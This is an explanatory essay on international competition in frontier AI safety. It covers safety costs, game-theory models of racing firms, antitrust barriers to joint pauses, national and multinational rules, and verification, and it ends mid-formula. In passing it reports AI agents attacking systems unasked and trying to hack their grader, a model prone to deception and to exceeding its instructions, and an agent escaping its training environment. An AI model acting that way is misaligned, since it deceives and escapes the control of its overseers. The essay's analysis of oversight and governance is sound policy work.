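# AI safety races between states: common minimum rules, mutual recognition or a joint project

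## Safety costs, competition and the reach of a government's rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In December 2026 the term covers the newest models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few organisations can build such a system. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies, because training a frontier model takes very large data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers. Belfield identified frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, as several governments did in their early rules. Capability is a better measure for discussing races, because companies and states compete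 over it.

The same abilities make these systems risky. People can misuse them to attack computer networks or design biological weapons, and the systems may also do things their developers never wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an episode that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, but also acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic. The damage from the swarm was small, but Amodei worried that a more capable one with the same faults could do much more. Researchers call the work of making an AI system act as people intend "alignment".

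### What safety costs

A developer can lower these risks, but usually has to give up time, money or performance to do so. This loss is the safety cost, which much of the literature calls the alignment tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, a short reference entry, defines that as the additional cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes three ways a system can lose to its rivals, which are performing worse, being more expensive and arriving later. These correspond to the three forms of safety cost.

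Image recognition gives a simple example of lost performance. Engineers can train a vision model to withstand pictures doctored to fool it, but the hardened model tends to do worse on ordinary pictures, according to *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*. The hardening also costs money, because it often needs more training examples and more complicated software.

The clearest example of lost time is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September the company announced that it would not do so, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in finishing its tasks, which was useful, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra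 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that in testing the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. Beaumont describes a delay and Jackson a cancellation, but the difference is smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it. The company's annual developers' conference opened on 29 September without the new model.

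Safety rules probably hurt the largest firms more through delay than through expense. Belfield expected complying with frontier regulation to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model. A company can absorb that expense, but it cannot recover the weeks in which its competitors kept working.

The EA Forum entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with a safety cost. One is to reduce it by finding methods that make a system safe without making it slower or worse. The other is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by coordinating them so that they accept it together. Better methods would ease competition between firms and between countries without requiring a treaty. Agreements between states take the second approach, and they matter to the extent that such methods fall short.

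### Paying alone

A developer that takes safety precautions its rivals skip may fall behind them. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thought that Anthropic might take advantage of the gap, and that the companies further behind (Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business) had huge incentives to push past their own safety concerns and release something. Promises to switch are weaker evidence than cancelled subscriptions, and Jackson did not report that any company had rushed, but the incentives are real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches competent people at most mental work, is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so those willing to drop safety may build it first.

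Two months later, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company was ready to extend it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay if the rival did not slow down too.

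The loss tends to occur, but it is not inevitable. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but there was clearly no rush to sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes an opposing pressure, a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose a company for its responsible practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the same practices. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed, and observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not.

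That unevenness is the reason for wanting a common rule. Amodei concedes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and asks for legislation requiring every frontier company to assess its risks, submit to outside testing and slow down where safety has not kept pace. A chief executive who has just accepted a delay has an obvious interest in seeing competitors accept one, and a common rule is meant to serve that interest.

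### One test for two kinds of race

A rule of that sort needs an authority to make and enforce it, so competition in AI can be sorted by whether any authority can bind all the competitors. A race is domestic if one government can hold every developer in it to the same requirement, and cross-border if no government can. Cross-border races include both competition between states and competition between companies that answer to different states. A national floor is a minimum safety requirement that one state imposes on every developer it can reach. It can settle a domestic race, but in a cross-border race it raises costs for only some of the competitors. Rendall and colleagues write that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is "challenging outside the bounds of the sovereign state".

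How much of the problem a government's rules can reach depends on where the developers are. In December 2026 the leading developers are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and SpaceX behind them. China has the strongest group outside the United States, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Its best models trail the American ones by some months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average gap at seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. France has Mistral, which is well behind the frontier. Britain's place is harder to state, as applying the test shows.

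A race between two American labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, is domestic because Congress can pass a law that binds both, even if it never does. When Amodei set out principles for a federal law in November 2026, no such law existed, and each company decided for itself when a model was safe enough. Congress had the authority to pass one but faced the ordinary political obstacles to doing so.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government can order the other country's labs, such as DeepSeek or Anthropic, to test a model before training a bigger one. Each government can put pressure on the other's companies. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, for example, and Belfield would make access to chips conditional on good regulation at home. Such measures can slow a foreign developer or give its government a reason to negotiate, but they do not put the developer under the same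 safety rule as its American competitors, so the race is cross-border.

In the third pairing, an American and a British lab, the two countries are close allies and their officials may agree on almost everything about AI safety, but neither country's legislature makes law for the other. A British company with no American owner, offices or customers would therefore be in a cross-border race with OpenAI, just as a Chinese company is. The alliance does make an agreement between the two governments easier to reach.

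The actual case is more complicated because Britain's best-known frontier lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists it under both countries but counts its models as American in the overall comparison. This choice matters because, at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's combined index of capability. The American government can bind both OpenAI and Google, and through Google its subsidiary, so from its point of view competition between the two labs meets the test for a domestic race. The British government can regulate what Google DeepMind does in Britain but not what OpenAI does in San Francisco, so it cannot equalise their costs.

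A government's rules can reach beyond its territory, because it can set conditions for any foreign company that wants to sell to its citizens. This reach is only partial, since the company can keep a model out of that market and continue developing it at home. Common rules can also come from an authority other than a national government. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers across its member states, so a French and a German lab compete under the same rules.

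Amodei's September essay proposes steps that one company can take alone, then coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and then coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. American and British labs both fall in the middle group. This division is based on trust and political system, and it is a sensible guide to which agreements will be hard to negotiate. The test of authority instead shows whether an agreement between governments is necessary at all.

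People disagree about how much depends on such agreements. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, but according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he seems to think that a slowdown inside the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead would allow. They differ on how long it will take to solve the rest of alignment. If a year or two is enough, a domestic rule would provide most of the safety benefit and an international one would be a backup, but if it takes much longer, the race between countries is the main problem.

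### Three remedies, and how to compare them

States have three broad ways to deal with a race that none of them can regulate alone.

Under a **multinational floor**, several states adopt the same minimum safety requirement, and each enforces it on the developers within its reach. An international body may inspect each state's rules and enforcement and certify the states that meet the common standard, an arrangement known as jurisdictional certification.

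Under **mutual recognition**, each state keeps its own safety checks but accepts the other's as a substitute. A model that has passed in one country can then enter the other without being tested again.

In a **joint project**, several governments sponsor and oversee one organisation that develops frontier AI for all of them. In Belfield's version, the United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership that begins with a pilot and later absorbs the remaining frontier projects.

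Common minimum rules, mutual recognition and a joint project should be judged by whether they remove cross-border pressure, at what cost, and how reliably. Cross-border pressure is the incentive for a developer or state to skimp on safety because a foreign rival might. An arrangement that leaves this incentive in place is no use, even if it costs little and lasts for decades.

An arrangement is "cheap" if the participants give up little to make it work. What they give up includes the safety cost itself, but if all three remedies require the same level of safety, they differ mostly in duplicate tests, inspectors' salaries, weeks spent waiting for approval, commercial and military secrets revealed to outsiders, and lost control over a technology that governments regard as vital. A government may care most about the losses that can't be measured in dollars.

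"Credible" means that each state has good grounds to expect the others to keep the agreement when breaking it would pay. Goodwill helps, but the harder requirement concerns time. Suppose that one state breaks the agreement in secret. Let *d* be the time the others need to discover this, *r* the time they need to respond effectively, and *b* the breakout time, which is how long the cheating state needs to gain a decisive advantage. The response comes soon enough only if

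*d* + *r* < *b*.

If discovering a violation takes four months and responding effectively takes another three, a party with a breakout time of six months can cheat with a month to spare. Other parties know this beforehand, so they have reason to cheat as well. Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, helps by shortening the time to discovery. Even a quick response won't deter cheating unless the threatened loss outweighs the gain.

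Closer monitoring makes international limits on AI more credible but also more burdensome for states. Rendall and colleagues raise two doubts about limits on the most advanced AI: whether anyone could verify them, and whether states would tolerate the monitoring that verification requires. Inspectors with wide access to data centres and training records will find a violation sooner than inspectors who read a yearly report, but they will also learn more of what the inspected state would prefer to keep private.

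## Competition among firms under one government, and how a common rule equalises it

A government that can bind every developer in a race can change what each gains by skimping on safety. A simple game shows how. Two firms are building similar frontier models, and each must choose whether to work carefully, which means spending on safety, or to work fast. Each firm's points measure its overall result, including its profit, its market position and its own share of the risk. If both firms are careful, each gets 3 points. If both go fast, each gets 1, because neither gains on the other and both run more risk. If only one goes fast, it takes most of the market and gets 4, while the careful firm gets 0.

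| If the other firm is | a careful firm gets | a fast firm gets | a fast firm gets, after a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| fast | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If a firm's rival is careful, the firm gets 4 points from speed and 3 from care. If the rival is fast, it gets 1 from speed and 0 from care. Speed is better by one point either way, so both firms choose it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm is reckless or wrong about the danger.

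Now suppose a government penalises speed by deducting 2 points from any firm that chooses it. Speed then brings 2 points against a careful rival, where care brings 3, and −1 against a fast rival, where care brings 0. Care is now the better choice whatever the other firm does. Both firms choose it and neither is penalised. Each gets 3 points, 2 more than it got without the rule, so a firm can sincerely want a law that restricts its own conduct.

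### When the penalty works

The penalty has to exceed the gain from speed, which is 1 point in this game. With a penalty of half a point, speed would still be the better choice, and both firms would simply score lower. Firms will also discount the penalty if they expect to escape it. If the government finds a breach with probability *q*, a penalty of 2 becomes an expected penalty of 2*q*, which exceeds 1 only when *q* is above one half. A regulator that finds half of breaches or fewer needs a heavier penalty or better inspection.

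In AI the gain from speed may be enormous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a total market of $30 trillion ahead of its share offering. An ordinary corporate fine would be small by comparison. Stopping a release is a stronger penalty because it takes away the gain from speed.

The rule must also cover every serious competitor, because an exempt firm will go fast and the careful firm will get 0. Firms must not be able to escape the rule by moving abroad, either. A firm that moves and goes fast gets 4 minus the cost of the move, so moving is worthwhile if it costs less than 1 point. Replacing large data centres and specialised staff is expensive, and a firm gains less by moving if the rule also covers everyone who sells in the home market.

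Both firms will choose care without a penalty if customers and recruits reward careful firms by more than 1 point, which is the effect Amodei hopes for from a race to the top. Repeated play can also encourage care, because a firm can promise to stay careful as long as its rival does, and to go fast for good if the rival cheats. A firm that cheats then gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, which leaves it worse off if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. But the promise only works if the firms can see what the other is doing and expect to keep competing. Frontier labs are secretive, and a firm that expects a decisive lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

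### A competitor outside the rule

If one of the two firms is replaced by a developer in another country that faces no penalty, the foreign firm still gets one point more by going fast, whatever the home firm does, so it goes fast. The home firm would then get −1 by going fast and 0 by being careful, so it stays careful, and the foreign firm gets 4.

The penalty still controls the home firm, but that firm can no longer count on its competitor being careful too. The home firm would have got 1 with no rule at all, so it now has a reason to lobby for repeal, and a government that worries about falling behind has a reason to agree. The public still faces the risks from a fast developer.

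These numbers are for two firms that are level. If the foreign firm is some months behind, the home firms can use part of that lead to work on safety before the loss begins. A domestic rule is therefore still worth having when there are foreign competitors, but the lead limits how much care it can add.

### What the firms have asked for

AI companies and their staff have described this problem in much the same terms, and their requests mostly concern the conditions that the game requires. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, which means AI designing and building its own successors. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. It warned that a company pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. In the game's terms, Anthropic was willing to be careful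 for 3 points but not for 0. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses this offer alongside earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network,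 who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The signatories committed only themselves and not their employers, so the statement is better evidence of what people inside the labs believe than of what the companies would accept.

Amodei's September essay went further and argued that the slowdown should begin. His reasons were the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer and the fact that AI had started to speed up AI development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, not that training halts. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are finally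 good enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails.

His three-step plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside specialists ongoing access like that of its own employees. The team checks whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines both the training process and the finished products. The second step is coordination within democracies to produce common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

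Embedded evaluators help find breaches. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else, and Altman called them a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Companies can probably accept observers more easily than delays, since observers reduce their privacy but do not by themselves hold up a model. However, a firm cannot safely limit its rate of progress alone.

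In his November sequel, Amodei turned the domestic part of this plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argues that such a federal law should set a minimum, so that individual states can go further in most areas. He also argues that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

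OpenAI had already asked for a binding federal framework in June. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and lists duties that overlap with Amodei's: risk evaluations, yearly independent audits, incident reports and security for model weights. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. A single law would be simpler to obey, but a stricter state law would also treat competitors equally if it applied to all of them.

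On 30 November, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using how well a model predicts text as the common measure. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind, but they do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal therefore lacks detection and a penalty, the two parts of the game that change a firm's choice.

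All these requests fit the prisoner's dilemma, but a company that only wanted to burden its rivals might also ask for common rules. The companies' conduct is better evidence than their proposals, and it includes several delays that put them at a disadvantage.

### Why the firms cannot simply agree on a pace

In principle, the two firms in the game could do without a government by signing a contract under which either pays a penalty of 2 if it goes fast. Both would then choose care. In the United States, such a contract might be illegal.

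Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and Felstead concludes that a court could condemn it per se.

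Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it contradicted the Sherman Act's premise that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the industry. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

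The features that make a joint pause credible also make it legally dangerous. Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have met defined safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing stops a lab from carrying on. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. A formal agreement with duties to notify, verification and consequences for labs that break it would hold best, but it would also give a plaintiff clear evidence of collusion.

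A statute largely removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead regards this as the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, could make a smaller improvement without Congress. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration among competitors, and new guidance could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

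ABC News reported Altman as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of anything the company does independently, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a model. The legal risk begins when it and a competitor promise each other to slow down. There are good reasons to keep that risk for most agreements. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A general exemption would also let companies present ordinary collusion as a safety measure.

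### Objections to a common rule

Critics can fairly ask why companies that want to slow down don't do so on their own. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has treated voluntary action as sufficient. When six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

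The objection has some force, because companies do sometimes accept a loss alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run and OpenAI when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost", a phrase Constantin quotes. A strict reading of the game would not predict any of this. But Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, and there is no sign that a company would give up that much by itself. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead notes that no lab paused. Voluntary restraint has so far lasted for weeks, and the purpose of a common rule would be to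 secure the much longer delays that alignment may require.

A second worry is that common rules would entrench the leading firms. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race, because the government would make its rivals adopt practices Anthropic already had. Amodei's own case for pacing gives this some support. If every firm slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead, and Amodei writes that pacing would give developers time for alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

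How far a rule protects the leader depends on its design. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so OpenAI would require government evaluations only for the most capable systems. A speed limit tends to preserve the gaps between firms, but a capability limit of the kind Altman and Brockman propose would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Meta's chief scientist also signed "Pacing the Frontier", which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the front-runners, since Meta is not one of them. The danger of entrenchment is a good reason to choose the rule carefully, but it does not remove the dilemma firms face.

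Karpf's deeper complaint is that the industry should not shape its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors, under threat of heavy fines. Without such backing, Karpf expects companies to capture their monitors. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. If the companies pay evaluators the same salaries as their own staff, the evaluators depend on the companies. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

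This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary monitoring, and it supports a rule with legal force. Karpf was writing in September, before the November sequel. In that sequel, Amodei asked Congress to require what Anthropic had been doing voluntarily and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

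Companies can still weaken a law by helping to draft it. Under OpenAI's June proposal, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, before public release. The centre could recommend changes but could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI does want enforceable consequences for companies that fail in their safety and reporting duties. But a company that took the test, published a bad result, explained its response and released the model anyway might face only criticism, so the proposal would penalise concealment more than speed.

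Some critics would rather use existing law. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability does penalise companies for rushing, but only after the damage is done, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability and add regulation.

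### The American floor so far

Without a federal law, the closest thing the United States has to a national minimum standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed the accord. Basu reported that the one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

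The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

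These commitments cover the leading American developers, which no earlier proposal by a single company could achieve. They do much less to detect and punish violations. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company that broke them would lose some goodwill at the White House but face no automatic financial penalty. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board could make the pledges harder to ignore if it had the power to investigate and penalise companies.

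Binding requirements have come mainly from US states. OpenAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the models for a federal law and says that they have requirements in common. The federal government can also act forcefully against developers. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. The threat of a penalty changes a firm's choices only if the firm knows which conduct will lead to it. When officials decide case by case, a careful firm has no assurance that its care will protect it or that a careless rival will be penalised.

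Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. Legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their leaders have backed calls for a bill. Stanton expects that the White House may not welcome one. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would require two-thirds majorities in both chambers.

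## Competition among states, and why a national rule stops at the border

Because foreign developers can carry on as before, many people conclude that a government has a reason to weaken its own national floor, or not to impose one at all. Their conclusion depends on four premises:

1. A national floor costs the developers under it time or performance.
2. It does not bind developers in other countries.
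3. A state is worse off if its developers fall behind foreign ones.
4. No authority above the states can impose the same floor on all of them.

If all four are true, a state that sincerely wants strict safety rules has a reason to make them weaker than it would if other states had the same rules. That reason disappears if any of the four is false. The last is almost certainly true, but the others hold only for some rules, developers and kinds of loss.

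### What a national floor costs

Safety rules may hold a country back less than their opponents think. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that good oversight often helps innovation. Companies report that well-designed governance makes development run more smoothly, and clear rules remove the uncertainty about liability that makes firms hesitate.

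Much of the research behind this comes from environmental law. Abiri cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and a 1995 argument by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde that a good rule can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of obeying it.

The comparison works well for rules about testing, reporting and record-keeping, which cost little compared with a frontier model, but less well for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A car maker can meet an emissions limit by designing a better engine and sell it, but no invention shortens a compulsory wait. If a rule sets a standard of safety instead of a delay, better alignment methods can make it easier to meet, though developers still have to find those methods first. A strict minimum rule therefore slows developers down, at least for now, while a light one may cost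 almost nothing and give foreign rivals almost no advantage.

### How far a large market can extend a rule

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer that has to comply in Europe may comply everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to build and maintain than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this voluntary spread of European rules by companies the "Brussels effect".

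The effect should be strongest for requirements that change how a developer trains a model. Training is so expensive that few companies would train a second, less careful version for other markets. A company can much more easily limit a warning label or an extra filter to European users.

Europe's leverage has limits. Abiri cites OpenAI's warning in 2023 that it might leave the European Union if the rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed, but Europe can impose only terms that sellers would accept rather than give up its market. Other governments can also push back, and Abiri describes American pressure on allies to loosen their AI rules.

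The Act also leaves out the activities that matter most in a race between states. It covers neither AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes nor research and testing before a model reaches the market. A foreign lab could train a dangerous model and use it to speed up its own research, or give it to its country's army, without ever coming under the Act.

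Open-weight models present a different problem because anyone can download the weights and run the model. Epoch AI notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models it tracked up to the end of 2025 were open-weight. An American company can run one on its own servers without buying anything from the Chinese lab that made it. The American government can regulate that company and any cloud provider that hosts the model, but the lab may have no American sales to lose. The lab's safeguards also offer little protection because, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out, users can remove them once they have the weights.

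American developers could lose customers this way if a floor applied to them but not to companies that deploy downloaded models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by only four months on average since January 2026, so a customer who switched would not give up much capability. In May Anthropic judged that businesses were still adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. It also saw signs that Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models closed. If they do, market rules will affect them more, because a lab that sells access to a closed model can lose customers.

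Whether market rules are enough depends on what the state is afraid of losing.

### Sales, firms and strategic position

A state whose developers fall behind can lose sales, firms or strategic position. These losses need different remedies, though people often treat them as one.

Lost sales are the simplest competitive pressure to address. If American developers spend longer on safety, some customers will buy from China instead. The US government can prevent this at home by applying its minimum safety rules to everyone who sells or deploys a model there, and a group of states could go further and ban imports from countries without adequate rules. But an American rule doesn't cover sales in Brazil or Indonesia. Those markets need a common product standard that most large buyers adopt, and mutual recognition would spare exporters from repeating the same tests in each country. None of these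 measures requires inspecting research laboratories.

American developers may not lose many sales from a short safety delay. According to DW, Chinese companies have concentrated on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology rather than on pushing the frontier. Customers satisfied with such a model probably chose it for its price, so releasing an American model six weeks earlier would not have won them back.

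The second possible loss is that firms move to a country with weaker rules. Moving is expensive, however, and few countries have the chips, electricity and staff to host a frontier developer. An American lab is also far more likely to move to a friendly country than to China, so an agreement among allies would address most of the risk even if China did not join.

Loss of strategic position is much harder to prevent. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software weaknesses and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

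A state can suffer this kind of loss even if nothing is sold and no company relocates, so market rules do not prevent it. A company can win back lost customers, but some strategists fear that the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI could dominate all the others permanently. The remedies are limits on development that each side can verify, or an arrangement, such as a joint project, that gives both sides a share in the result. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that falls between these remedies, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether the bargain can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

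A government that does not separate these losses can easily choose the wrong remedy. Mutual recognition with Britain would save American exporters some money, but it would not reassure the Pentagon about China.

### No government above the governments

The European Union can bind France and Germany because both gave it that power by joining. No organisation has similar power over the United States and China. The United Nations Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, but either country can veto them.

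That leaves treaties, which states can refuse to join and can usually leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight agreements or sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most instead covered how a single state could withdraw. Finke also considered an AI treaty whose members had no technical means of stopping each other's development. A great power would then have little reason to comply apart from its reputation.

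States can still bind themselves by agreement, but the agreement has to be worth keeping for each of them. A domestic law does not have to meet this condition, because the police and the courts can enforce it against a firm that would profit from breaking it.

### A leader, a follower and a one-sided rule

The game in the previous section had two evenly matched competitors, but the United States is ahead of China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between unequal teams. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

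Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In one version of the model, all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the follower by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can still win if it cuts its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, which is also the follower's expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and that prospect is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. So the follower gains by undercutting only if

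*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*,

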